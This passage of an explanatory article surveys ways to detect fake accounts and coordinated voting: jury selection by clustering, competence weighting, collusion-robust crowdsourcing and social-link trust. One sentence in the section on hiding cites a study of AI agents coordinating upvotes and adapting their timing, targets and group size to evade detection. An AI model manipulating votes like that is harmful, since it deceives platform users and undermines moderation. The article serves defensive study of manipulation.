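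| Can the group tell good posts from bad ones? | Correctness on good posts, on bad posts, and the average |
| How much damage does an attack do? | The same three figures for attacked rounds |
| Which errors matter most? | Expected payoff |
| How good are the individual voters? | Mean competence |
| How many false votes would change the result? | Votes to flip |
| How does a crowd compare with individuals at solving puzzles? | Crowd IQ |
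| Does a jury exclude the right accounts? | Shares of fake accounts missed and authentic voters excluded |

To judge whether a group is right, someone must know the correct answer. Anyone can count how many votes it would take to flip a result without knowing that answer, but a large margin is reassuring only if the result is correct. For example, 10,000 bought upvotes make the approval of a worthless post look very secure.

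In a simulation, the programmer sets the correct answers. A platform needs an arbiter, such as a panel of fact-checkers, to decide what is correct. Jahn and colleagues accept that the MCS is meaningless without a commonly acknowledged arbiter. They also warn that the choice of standard can marginalise groups who reject it, and recommend defining quality carefully and publishing the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the truth about some questions may remain uncertain even with all future evidence.

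An arbiter's mistakes distort the score. If a group is right 98 per cent of the time, and an arbiter whose errors are unrelated to the group's is right 90 per cent of the time, the group will score only about 88 per cent. Shared errors can raise the score. If the group and the arbiter are each right 80 per cent of the time but always err together because they rely on the same misleading reports, the group will score 100 per cent.

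## Selecting a jury by finding accounts that vote together

A platform can try to exclude false votes instead of relying on honest users to outvote them. A jury selection procedure uses voting records to choose which accounts belong to the jury, and the platform then takes the majority among those accounts alone. The procedures in this section look for accounts whose votes are too closely related to be independent.

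### Testing voters for independence

*Improving Judgment Reliability in Social Networks via Jury Theorems* (Galeazzi, Rendsvig and Slavkovik, 2019) proposes selecting a set of voters who pass a statistical test of independence, then using a jury theorem to find the reliability of their majority. It treats likes and retweets as votes and describes five procedures, each of which gives up some reliability to reduce the number of tests. In the most efficient procedure, the number of tests grows only as a low power of the number of users.

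Each test can still need an enormous amount of data. Galeazzi and colleagues use the example of the chi-squared test, which compares how often each pattern of votes occurs with how often it would occur if the voters were independent. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns for *n* voters, which is 1,024 for 10 voters and more than a billion for 30. Jahn and colleagues point out that the test needs at least one observation of every pattern, so testing 1,000 voters together would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ voting rounds. The correct answers must also be known, because the jury theorem requires votes to be independent given the correct answer.

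Testing voters two at a time would need far less data, but every pair can pass the test even when the group as a whole is not independent. Suppose two accounts vote by tossing coins, and a third upvotes whenever the first two agree and downvotes whenever they differ. Any two of these accounts vote independently of each other, but their votes together determine the vote of the remaining one.

Jahn and colleagues therefore group accounts with similar voting records and exclude the groups whose votes don't help predict which posts are good. They don't try to prove that anyone is independent.

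### A crowd with known fakes

They tested this idea on a simulated crowd, in which they knew which accounts were fake. Each honest voter gets a new competence for every post, drawn evenly from 0.65 to 0.95, because people know more about some subjects than others. The inauthentic accounts are of three types:

- boosters, which vote on a shared cue, such as a post's source or a tag from their operator, and ignore its quality;
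- distorters, which vote against their own belief about quality when a second shared cue is present;
- lone wolves, which behave like distorters but each follow a private cue, so they don't coordinate.

Each type has one version that casts false upvotes, one that casts false downvotes and one that does both. Most of them vote honestly as camouflage when they have no cue to act on. The full crowd has 1,000 honest voters and 100 accounts of each of the nine inauthentic kinds, and most tests use parts of it.

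Three noise levels determine how often the cues appear. At low noise, the boosters' cue is on 75 per cent of posts and the other cues are on 90 per cent. Every cue is on 50 per cent of posts at medium noise and 10 per cent at high noise. The fake accounts are therefore usually well hidden at high noise. The exception is the downvoting boosters, which attack posts *without* the cue and so are most active at high noise.

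A short calculation gives the scores of a crowd with 100 honest voters and 100 upvoting boosters. If a share *c* of posts have the cue, the boosters get all of those approved, which is the right result for the 75 per cent that are good. On the other posts everybody votes honestly, and the majority is practically always right. The MCS should therefore be

$$0.75\,c+(1-c)$$

This is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25, or 81.25 per cent, at low noise, 87.5 per cent at medium noise and 97.5 per cent at high noise. The simulated scores are within 0.2 percentage points of these figures. The same formula applies to upvoting distorters, because they also upvote everything when they see their cue. At low noise it gives 77.5 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent in the simulation.

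It takes about 167 honest voters to offset 100 boosters, which fits the simulation, where the majority recovers between 125 and 225 honest voters. The table shows how quickly the majority improves over that range in rounds when the boosters attack, calculated from binomial probabilities.

| Honest voters | Boosters' share of votes | Majority right on bad posts | MCS in attacked rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
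| 125 | 44.4% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 150 | 40.0% | 13% | 78% |
| 175 | 36.4% | 69% | 92% |
| 200 | 33.3% | 95% | 99% |
| 225 | 30.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

### From voting records to a jury

The procedure starts from the correlation between every two accounts' votes on 500 posts. Honest voters are correlated because they respond to the same truth. Boosters are more strongly correlated with each other than with honest voters, but the difference shrinks as they hide more. The simulation's design implies these correlations:

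| Noise | Two honest voters | Two upvoting boosters | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

With 500 posts, the sampling error of one correlation is about 0.04. At high noise, no single pair of accounts is enough to identify a booster, so the method has to combine evidence from many pairs.

It does this by singular value decomposition, which breaks the table of correlations into a few underlying patterns. Jahn and colleagues keep the two strongest, so each account becomes a point on a plane, close to accounts with similar correlations.

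Jahn and colleagues compare two clustering methods for dividing these points into groups. A Gaussian mixture model treats the points as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimates each cloud's position and shape, while k-means assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres. For each method, they try between 2 and 20 clusters and use a statistical criterion to choose the number.

The clusters don't reveal which accounts are honest, so the next step uses the true quality of the posts. For each post, the procedure averages the votes within each cluster. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts quality from these averages, by choosing the weights β that minimise

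$$-\log L(\beta)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\beta_j|$$

Here *L* measures how well the weights predict the true qualities, β*ⱼ* is the weight on cluster *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This penalty, known as the lasso, reduces a cluster's weight to exactly zero if the cluster adds too little to the prediction. The procedure labels every account in a zero-weight cluster inauthentic and every other account authentic.

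This rule has two weaknesses. First, it checks only whether a cluster's weight is zero. A cluster that is reliably wrong predicts quality very well, with a negative weight, so it would pass as authentic unless the regression dropped it as redundant beside the honest voters. Second, the lasso tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the rest. If the clustering step splits honest voters into two groups, the regression may discard one even though it is as accurate as the other.

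To make the labels more reliable, the procedure runs five times on random resamples of the voting rounds. An account joins the jury only if at least four of the five runs label it authentic. If the runs were independent and each had a 20 per cent chance of passing a fake account, that account would have a 0.7 per cent chance of joining the jury. An honest voter with an 80 per cent chance of passing each run would have a 26 per cent chance of being left out. The resamples share data, so the real effect is smaller, but the rule still favours keeping fakes out over letting honest voters in.

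### How well the selection worked

The hardest test combined 100 honest voters with all 900 inauthentic accounts. The last column gives the make-up of the average jury.

| Noise | Method | Honest voters excluded | Inauthentic accounts missed | Honest + inauthentic jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gaussian mixture | 4% | 3% | 96 + 27 |
| Low | k-means | 20% | 43% | 80 + 387 |
| Medium | Gaussian mixture | 11% | 4% | 89 + 36 |
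| Medium | k-means | 7% | 48% | 93 + 432 |
| High | Gaussian mixture | 50% | 35% | 50 + 315 |
| High | k-means | 31% | 56% | 69 + 504 |

The Gaussian mixture was much better at finding inauthentic accounts, and at low and medium noise it also produced more accurate juries. At low noise, k-means raised the MCS of the average jury from 66.2 to 82.2 per cent. But in the rounds where both boosters and distorters were active, the score stayed at 74.8 per cent, the same as with no selection.

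Both methods did better against one kind of fake account at a time, and upvoting boosters never defeated their average juries. Against upvoting distorters at high noise, k-means missed 44 per cent of the fake accounts on average. Its average jury still scored 99.9 per cent, but its worst-case jury scored 97.6 per cent, the same as the whole crowd.

At medium and high noise, upvoting boosters and upvoting distorters follow the same voting rule and see their cues equally often, so their voting records should be statistically identical. Yet the Gaussian mixture missed 13 per cent of the boosters and none of the distorters, with almost no variation between runs. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, so the cause is probably in how the simulation or the analysis was programmed.

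The jury scores also need to be interpreted with care, because Jahn and colleagues scored "expected juries" built from average error rates, rather than the juries that the procedures selected in each run. They lowered all the error rates together by two standard deviations for the best case and raised them by the same amount for the worst case, keeping each rate between 0 and 100 per cent.

At low noise, k-means excluded 20 per cent of honest voters on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points. That is the largest standard deviation possible for a share with a mean of 20 per cent, and it arises only if the share is always 0 or 100 per cent. So k-means must have excluded nearly all the honest voters in about one run in five and almost none in the others, which fits a procedure that accepts or rejects whole clusters. A jury like the average one, with 80 honest voters and 387 inauthentic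 accounts, would therefore hardly ever occur.

At high noise, the worst-case juries did no better than the unfiltered crowd, whichever method selected them. The Gaussian mixture excluded 50 per cent of honest voters on average, and its worst case adds 52 percentage points, which leaves no honest voters. Its average juries still outperformed the crowd at this noise level.

More data did not solve the problem. When Jahn and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 1,000 at high noise, the Gaussian mixture missed fewer upvoting boosters (11 per cent instead of 19) and upvoting distorters (25 per cent instead of 47), but it excluded more honest voters (73 per cent instead of 50). This may be partly because the lasso tends to drop redundant clusters. Raising the number of honest voters to 1,000 made little difference at high noise. It helped at low and medium noise, where both methods then excluded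 about 1 per cent of honest voters or fewer.

### Doing without known answers

A platform that knows the quality of 500 posts could use a simpler method and count how often each account is right. At medium noise, an upvoting booster is right on 40 per cent of bad posts and an honest voter on 80 per cent. About 125 of the 500 posts are bad, which is enough to separate the two groups almost perfectly. At high noise the figures are 72 and 80 per cent, and a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify roughly one in seven boosters and one in seven honest voters. The Gaussian mixture missed a similar share of boosters but excluded only 1 per cent of honest voters. Clustering therefore seems most useful when fake accounts vote much like honest voters, though Jahn and colleagues did not compare it with a simple count.

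They reply that only the labelling step uses the answers, and that other assumptions about honest voters could replace them. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, show one way to do without answers. They measure how far each batch of a product's ratings departs from the product's usual distribution of stars, and subtract the departure expected from chance. Only then do they check which accounts took part. The score of account *u* is

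$$S_u=\sum_t a_{u,t}\,d_t$$

where *dₜ* is the excess departure in batch *t* and *aᵤ,ₜ* is the number of ratings the account gave in it. A busy honest account takes part in batches with positive and negative values, which tend to cancel. An account that keeps appearing where ratings are distorted builds up a high score.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on real Amazon reviews. In selected batches of 30, they changed six ratings to five stars and assigned them to invented accounts. When they used each invented account only once, the score was no better than guessing. When they used each one 16 times, an invented account outranked a real reviewer about 80 per cent of the time. In a stricter test, they used each account eight times and compared it with another invented account that had identical activity in unaltered batches. The attacking account scored higher 74 per cent of the time.

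The method can't find disposable accounts, which never build up a record. In a separate simulation, it also failed when the campaign never paused, because honest accounts then took part in distorted batches as often as fake ones.

Ratings also change over time without any manipulation, which makes attacks harder to detect. In later batches that nobody had altered, Amazon ratings already differed from the usual distribution by 0.104 on average, more than the 0.076 that the attack added. In their main tests, Guo and colleagues handled this by comparing each attacked batch with an unaltered copy of itself, which a platform wouldn't have. When they ranked about 1.68 million accounts without such copies, an investigator working down the list would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones. Sorting by number of reviews would have taken only 907 checks, because few real accounts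 had as many reviews in the sample as the planted ones.

### Finding groups on real platforms

Data on real likes is hard to obtain, though Jahn and Rendsvig (2023) collected 30 days of it in *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*. Most tests with known campaigns use other actions, such as reposts, links and hashtags, but the basic problem is still to find a group of accounts that act together among many that don't.

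Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, calculate when coordinated accounts can be detected. For each pair of accounts, they estimate a p-value, the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as close together in time as that pair did. The average of −ln *p* is 1 for independent pairs and 1 + μ for coordinated pairs, where μ is the signal strength. When μ is 1, a typical p-value for a coordinated pair is about 0.14, compared with 0.37 for an independent pair.

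For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, no test is reliable if μ is below

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\ \frac{\sqrt2\,n}{k^{2}}\right\}$$

More precisely, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed group then add up to at least 0.34 for any test. Fast tests can detect the group once μ exceeds

$$\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt n}{k-1},\ \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}\right\}$$

Between the two limits, searching every possible set of *k* accounts may succeed, but it would take far too long in a large crowd. In a population of 10,000, the limits are as follows.

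| Coordinated accounts | No reliable test below μ = | Fast tests work above μ = |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

An operator with 300 accounts can therefore make them much harder to find by running them as ten separate groups of 30. Splitting them reduces the operator's influence unless the groups sometimes attack the same post, and each time they do, they create new evidence that connects them.

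Iannucci and colleagues compared these limits with 26 known influence campaigns and seven kinds of action, such as reposting the same post. To find groups, they used a method related to the decomposition that Jahn and colleagues use, and specified how many accounts it should return. They measured success by the F₁ score, which is 1 if the method returns exactly the campaign's accounts and 0 if it returns none of them. Where the theory predicted that fast tests would work, the median score was between 0.39 and 0.48, depending on what they assumed about independent accounts. Where the theory did not predict this, the median was at most 0.04.

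More troublingly, they found that closely connected groups exist almost everywhere, whether or not they are campaigns. Under one set of assumptions, 51 combinations of campaign and action had signals too weak to detect. The search still found a group significantly more connected than chance in 47 of them, but in only 15 did the group contain significantly more of the campaign's accounts than a random selection would. When they pooled all seven kinds of action, a median of only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts in the group belonged to the campaign.

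Popular posts and very active users can produce such groups, because accounts that react to the same news often act at the same time. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, allow for both when measuring how similar two accounts are. On nine known campaigns with more than 152,000 accounts, combining evidence from several kinds of behaviour and several partner accounts improved detection, but results varied between campaigns.

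Accounts that do coordinate may still be honest. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, a 2025 paper, points to activists and grassroots campaigns, who coordinate openly and believe what they post. It adds that researchers are good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

Labelling whole clusters makes these mistakes worse. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) applies singular value decomposition and clustering to real retweets. The cluster with the most suspected coordinated users contained 1,212 of them, just over a tenth of its members. Excluding the whole cluster would silence almost nine other users for each suspect, and some of the suspects may only have answered a request to share a post.

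### Hiding and influence

The fake accounts in the simulation follow fixed rules, but a real operator can change tactics. Jahn and colleagues answer that an account isn't influencing the result when it votes honestly to avoid detection. Upvoting boosters that attack three quarters of posts get three quarters of the bad posts approved, and are easy to find. If they attack only a tenth of posts, they are harder to find but get only a tenth of the bad posts approved.

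This argument is good against operators who want to influence many posts but weaker against one who cares about a single post. An account could vote honestly on 1,000 harmless posts and falsely on one dangerous hoax. Its record would be almost the same as an honest user's, and the MCS would hardly register the attack.

An operator can also rotate accounts. Suppose the operator has 1,000 accounts and uses a random 100 of them for each attack. Each account then takes part in a tenth of the attacks, but any two take part together in only about one attack in a hundred. The operator needs ten times as many accounts as they would if they used the same 100 every time.

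Some ways of hiding take even less effort. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) notes that many detection methods rely on the timing of posts, which is "trivially easy to change". The procedures of Jahn and colleagues ignore timing, so they don't have this weakness. But *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes accounts that also coordinate with random users to obscure their real group, and voters could do the same by copying strangers' votes. The operator can also learn from experience. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers coordinated upvoting by AI agents on the social network Moltbook, assumes an attacker who can see whether a post gains visibility or disappears, and who adjusts the timing, targets and group size in response.

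Jahn and colleagues suggest making new accounts harder to exploit by ignoring a user's first votes and displaying later ones only after the user has cast enough. An operator would have to build up a record for every account before using it, and the platform would have data for jury selection from the start. This would help most against disposable accounts and less against operators who buy or take over old accounts with an honest record.

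The long records these procedures need are also hard to get in practice, since few people vote on the same 500 posts. Jahn and colleagues say that the procedures can handle missing votes, and that only the inauthentic accounts need to reappear from round to round, because honest voters are independent and so interchangeable. They did not simulate a crowd in which most users skip most posts.

### Excluding honest voters

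A stricter selection procedure keeps out more fake accounts but also excludes more honest voters. Jahn and colleagues favour strictness, arguing that a small honest jury is nearly as accurate as a large one, while a few fake accounts can do great damage.

Removing an honest voter with competence *p* lowers the correct side's expected lead by 2*p* − 1, while removing an account that is always wrong raises it by 1. For each such account it removes, a procedure can therefore also exclude up to 1/(2*p* − 1) honest voters without reducing the expected lead. That is about 1.7 voters at a competence of 0.8, and ten at 0.55.

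The same asymmetry holds for the probability of a correct majority. With 101 honest voters, each with a competence of 0.55, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. Excluding 50 of them at random lowers this to 76 per cent. Keeping all 101 and admitting ten accounts that always vote wrong lowers it to 50 per cent.

Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that excluding people's votes is a form of censorship. They consider it justified against coordinated inauthentic accounts, but warn that it may also exclude individuals because they happen to vote like the fakes, or whole groups because they disagree with the platform's definition of quality. In their examples, a platform that defines quality as following the principles of journalism might exclude followers of the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, and one that defined it in the 1970s as sharing the ideals of a mainstream civil rights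 organisation might have excluded supporters of the Combahee River Collective, a black feminist group. They recommend telling users when the platform has excluded their votes and letting them appeal. Operators of fake accounts could appeal too, but appealing for many accounts would add to their costs.

Group exclusion would also weaken the argument that losing honest voters does little harm. In the simulation, honest voters differ only by chance, so any 50 of them are as good a jury as any other 50. On a real platform, the excluded voters may share a profession, a language or a political view and therefore vote alike. If they also know the most about a subject, the remaining jury will be less competent on posts about that subject, however many members it has.

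## Weighting voters by accuracy and trust

Excluding an account throws away all of its votes. A platform that knows how accurate each voter is can instead count everybody and give more weight to the more accurate voters. If the voters are independent, an exact formula gives the weight each one should get.

### The Nitzan–Paroush weight

Suppose that a post is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone votes. A voter with competence *p* is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to choose an answer when it is right as when it is wrong, so each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by that ratio. A voter at 0.9 multiplies them by 9, and one at 0.6 by 1.5. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up the weights on each side and choose the heavier side. The weight of a voter is

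$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that no other rule makes fewer errors when the voters are independent and the group knows their competences.

In a group of one expert with a competence of 0.9 and four weaker voters with 0.6, a simple majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 2.20 and each weaker voter's is 0.41, or 1.62 for all four together. The expert decides every question, so the weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time. It would take six weaker voters, all in agreement, to outvote the expert. With 20 weaker voters, the weighted vote would be right about 92 per cent of the time and the simple majority 86 per cent.

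A voter with a competence of one half gets a weight of zero, and a voter below one half gets a negative weight. An account that is right only 20 per cent of the time has a weight of −1.39, the negative of the weight for an honest voter who is right 80 per cent of the time. Once the platform has identified the account, its votes are as informative as the honest voter's. If an operator's accounts vote independently and the platform knows their accuracy, the operator's best strategy is to make them vote at random, which makes them harmless.

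An account that upvotes everything would get a weight of 1.10 if 75 per cent of posts were good. The platform can avoid this by weighting upvotes and downvotes separately. If an account upvotes a share *s* of good posts and *u* of bad ones, its upvote multiplies the odds that a post is good by *s*/*u*. For an account that upvotes everything, this ratio is 1, so its votes have no effect.

Weights do not correct for bloc voting. In the earlier example of 101 honest voters and 30 copies of one operator's judgement, everyone has the same competence and therefore the same weight, so the weighted vote is a simple majority vote.

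### Choosing a jury by error rate

Cao, She and colleagues (2012), in *Whom to Ask?*, use individual accuracy to select a jury instead. They consider somebody who wants to put a yes-or-no question to a few well-chosen Twitter users and follow the majority. Their measure is the jury error rate, the probability that more than half of the jurors are wrong. For a jury of odd size *n* in which *C* jurors are wrong, it is

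$$\text{JER}=\Pr\left(C\ge\frac{n+1}{2}\right)$$

Replacing a juror with a more accurate one never raises a jury's error rate, so the best jury of a given size consists of the most accurate candidates. The algorithm sorts the candidates by accuracy, calculates the error rate of the top one, three, five and so on, and keeps the jury with the lowest error rate. It builds up the distribution of *C* from smaller groups, so it doesn't have to list every combination of wrong jurors.

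In their example, seven candidates have error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Jury | Jury error rate |
|---|---|
| Best one | 10.0% |
| Best three | 7.2% |
| Best five | 7.0% |
| All seven | 8.5% |

The fourth and fifth candidates help slightly, because their votes can correct a better juror's mistake. The last two are each better than a coin toss, but they do harm because they too often outvote better jurors. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Cao and colleagues found that the best jury became much smaller once the average error rate passed one half.

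If jurors want payment, choosing the best jury becomes much harder, and no fast method is known that always finds the best one within a budget. Cao and colleagues therefore use an approximate method. In the example, the fourth and fifth candidates are too expensive for a budget of one dollar. Adding the two cheapest candidates to the best three would raise the error rate to 10.4 per cent, so it is better to leave part of the budget unspent.

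Selection is a crude form of weighting in which every weight is one or zero. Giving all seven candidates Nitzan–Paroush weights would reduce the error rate to 5.7 per cent, because the two weakest could then settle close votes without often overruling the best. The advantage of selecting a jury is that it requires only a correct ranking of the candidates, whereas weighting requires a fairly good estimate of each one's competence.

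Cao and colleagues had no such estimates for Twitter. They ranked users by who retweeted whom, using the methods search engines use to rank pages, and converted the scores into error rates. Their formula gives the top user an error rate of one in ten billion. They didn't check these figures against questions with known answers, so the near-zero jury error rates they report for Twitter don't show that the juries would be right. Retweets measure popularity, and an operator can produce them with the same accounts that cast the false votes.

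### Estimating competence from past answers

A better source is each voter's record on questions whose answers the platform knows. Berend and Kontorovich first show what is possible when competences are known exactly. They define the committee potential as

$$\Phi=\sum_i\left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and prove that the weighted vote errs with probability at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$. The error is small only if Φ is large. A voter at 0.9 adds as much to Φ as about 22 voters at 0.6. One at 0.1 adds just as much as one at 0.9, since the rule reverses that voter's answers.

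When competences have to be estimated, no single rule is best for every possible set of voters. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich weight each vote by the voter's observed share of correct answers minus one half. They prove that a large enough committee becomes reliable even if each voter has answered only one test question, provided the voters' competences are far enough from one half. The committee may have to be very large, and weighting by such a short record can be much worse than not weighting at all. For voters who are each right with probability 0.6, their bound guarantees about 98 per cent accuracy with 5,000 voters, while Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee for a simple majority of 200. Four in ten of these honest voters fail their one test question, and the rule reverses their votes.

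When voters have long records, the platform can put each voter's observed share of correct answers into the Nitzan–Paroush formula. Berend and Kontorovich prove a guarantee that uses only these observed figures. For nine voters who each scored 90 per cent, it requires about 32,400 test questions per voter to limit the chance of a wrong decision to 5 per cent. This is very conservative, since nine independent voters who are each right 90 per cent of the time would reach a wrong decision only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

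The formula also gives an infinite weight to anyone with a perfect record, including a new account that has answered three questions. One way round this is to start from an assumption about how competence varies among voters. If every value is equally likely at first, a voter with *k* correct answers out of *m* gets the weight

$$\log\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$$

A new account then starts with a weight of zero, and three correct answers out of three raise its weight to 1.39. This rule is optimal if the starting assumption is right, but Berend and Kontorovich could not calculate how often it errs.

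### Estimating competence without answers

Platforms seldom know the answers to enough questions to measure each voter's accuracy directly. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to estimate the answers and the voters' accuracy together. In their model, each voter has a separate accuracy for each possible true answer, and votes are independent of one another given the true answer. In a simpler version, the "one-coin" model, each voter has a single accuracy whichever answer is correct.

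The usual procedure starts by taking the majority's answers as correct. It scores each voter against those answers, then weights the votes by these scores to get new answers. It repeats the scoring and weighting until the answers stop changing. Each round fits the votes better, but the final result depends on the initial answers. If false votes won many of the early majorities, the procedure may rate the fake accounts as accurate and the honest voters as inaccurate.

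Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid starting from the majority by using a pattern in how voters agree. Score an upvote as +1 and a downvote as −1, and let *b* be the share of good posts minus the share of bad ones. If two voters are independent and have balanced accuracies π₁ and π₂, the covariance of their votes is

$$(1-b^2)(2\pi_1-1)(2\pi_2-1)$$

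A voter's accuracy contributes the same factor to their covariance with every other voter. Suppose Ann has a balanced accuracy of 0.9 and Ben 0.8. Ann's covariance with any third voter is then 4/3 times Ben's, so the platform can tell that she is more accurate without knowing the correct answers. The spectral method applies this comparison to all voters at once. It finds the single list of factors that best reproduces the whole table of covariances and uses those factors as weights.

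In a simulation with 100 voters and 600 questions, the most accurate voter ranked first at least 80 per cent of the time and almost always in the top five. The weights are less spread out than the Nitzan–Paroush weights. In the example of one voter at 0.9 and four at 0.6, the expert would get exactly as much weight as the other four combined. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do poorly when one voter is much better than the rest.

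The covariances also stay the same if every factor changes sign. Voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 therefore produce the same covariances as voters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. To choose between the two sets of accuracies, Parisi and colleagues assume that most voters are better than random.

They also consider a colluding group, or cartel, whose members try to match a target of their own. One list of factors can then no longer reproduce the table, which takes two. If the target is unrelated to the truth, one list belongs to the honest voters and the other to the cartel, and the method uses whichever is stronger. The strength of each group is the sum over its members of

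$$(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)^2$$

where the accuracy of cartel members is how well they match their target. With enough questions, the method gives a weaker cartel no weight at all. In simulations where a fifth of the voters belonged to a cartel, it was still nearly perfect, while majority voting was well short of that.

The same formula shows that the spectral method is seriously vulnerable to bots. A hundred honest voters with a competence of 0.8 have a total strength of 36, and each perfectly obedient account has a strength of 1, so the method follows a cartel of 37 such accounts. A simple majority would withstand up to about 60. At a competence of 0.6, five obedient accounts can outweigh 100 honest voters. If honest voters are all equally accurate, the spectral method tolerates a larger cartel than a simple majority does only when those voters follow the truth more closely than the cartel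 follows its orders, which is unlikely when software casts the cartel's votes.

Weighting methods can fail in other ways as the number of saboteurs grows. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. A weighted majority became less accurate than a simple one when saboteurs made up about 30 per cent of the workers, while two statistical methods kept their accuracy up to about 35 per cent. The amount of data per voter matters too. In simulations for *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018), Dawid and Skene's method stayed accurate with nearly 50 per cent saboteurs when each worker had labelled 100 items. When most workers had labelled only a few, a method that pooled similar workers did better. The second case is more realistic because most users of a platform vote rarely.

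### Collusion with an honest majority

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows the fake accounts to collude perfectly and vote in any way. It requires at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* voters to follow the one-coin model with an error rate below one half. For 100 voters, that means 52 honest voters, and the platform doesn't need to know who they are.

Their method rests on how often each pair of voters agrees. If voters *j* and *k* have error rates ε*ⱼ* and ε*ₖ*, the probability that they agree is

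$$1-\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_k+2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k+2c_{jk}$$

where *cⱼₖ* measures how far their error rates rise and fall together from post to post. It is zero whenever at least one of the two is honest, because an honest voter's error rate never changes. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that only one set of error rates can fit all the agreement rates while leaving *n*/2 + 2 voters with no such connection to anyone. The platform can then weight those voters by their accuracy and ignore the rest.

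The condition is stricter than it looks, because honest voters' error rates also rise and fall together with the difficulty of the posts. Halving the guaranteed error in the estimates can also take 256 times as many shared posts. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) studies how to recover a table like Parisi and colleagues' when some of its entries are arbitrarily wrong.

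Any method that uses only the votes needs an honest majority of some kind. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which exactly half of the voters are honest, and the agreement rates fit equally well whether the accurate and independent voters are the first half or the second.

### When most accounts are fake

Agreement among voters does not show that they are honest, because fake accounts can agree on invented answers just as honest voters agree on the truth. Suppose 40 honest voters are each right 80 per cent of the time, and an operator has 60 fake accounts. The operator invents a false set of answers and makes each account follow it 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The fake accounts then agree with each other as often as the honest voters do, so anyone who sees only the votes sees two equally consistent groups and cannot tell that the larger one is fake.

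In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) use a few trusted ratings to tell reliable raters from colluding ones. They assume that a fraction α of the raters are reliable, possibly far less than half, and that the rest may collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large group. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large, so if a fifth of the raters are reliable, there are at most five. The platform can find the reliable group by rating some randomly chosen items itself.

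The method fills in missing ratings by looking for a table in which many raters have similar preferences, because most pairs of raters have rated no items in common and can't be compared directly. It also lets each rater choose only a fixed number of items as the best. Otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to one in ten.

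The number of trusted ratings needed doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. Suppose half of the items are good, a fifth of the raters are reliable, and the platform tolerates a quality loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the proof requires about 200 trusted ratings, which is practical, but also 2.5 million ratings from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the second figure can probably be improved. Until it is, the theorem is better evidence that trusted ratings can overcome a fake majority than that a platform could use this method.

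*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also allows fake accounts to outnumber honest ones if the platform has extra information. For questions with two answers, its approach can in principle work with as few as five honest voters, if they differ from each other and the fake accounts can't see their votes. The last condition would be hard to meet on a platform with public vote totals.

### Trust from social links

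Trust can also be based on who knows whom. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system designed on the assumption that an operator can create any number of fake accounts but has difficulty persuading real users to link to them. SumUp starts from a trusted account, the vote collector, and counts a vote only if a chain of links with unused capacity connects the voter to the collector.

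Most links have room for one vote per post. If an operator has 1,000 fake accounts but only ten links from honest users, about ten of the false votes get through. Links near the collector need more room, or they would block honest votes. SumUp therefore hands out tickets from the collector, roughly one for each vote it expects. Each user keeps one ticket and passes the rest outwards. Each ticket passed along a link makes room for one more vote on it. Fake accounts close to the collector can exploit this extra room, but that is unlikely if they have few links.

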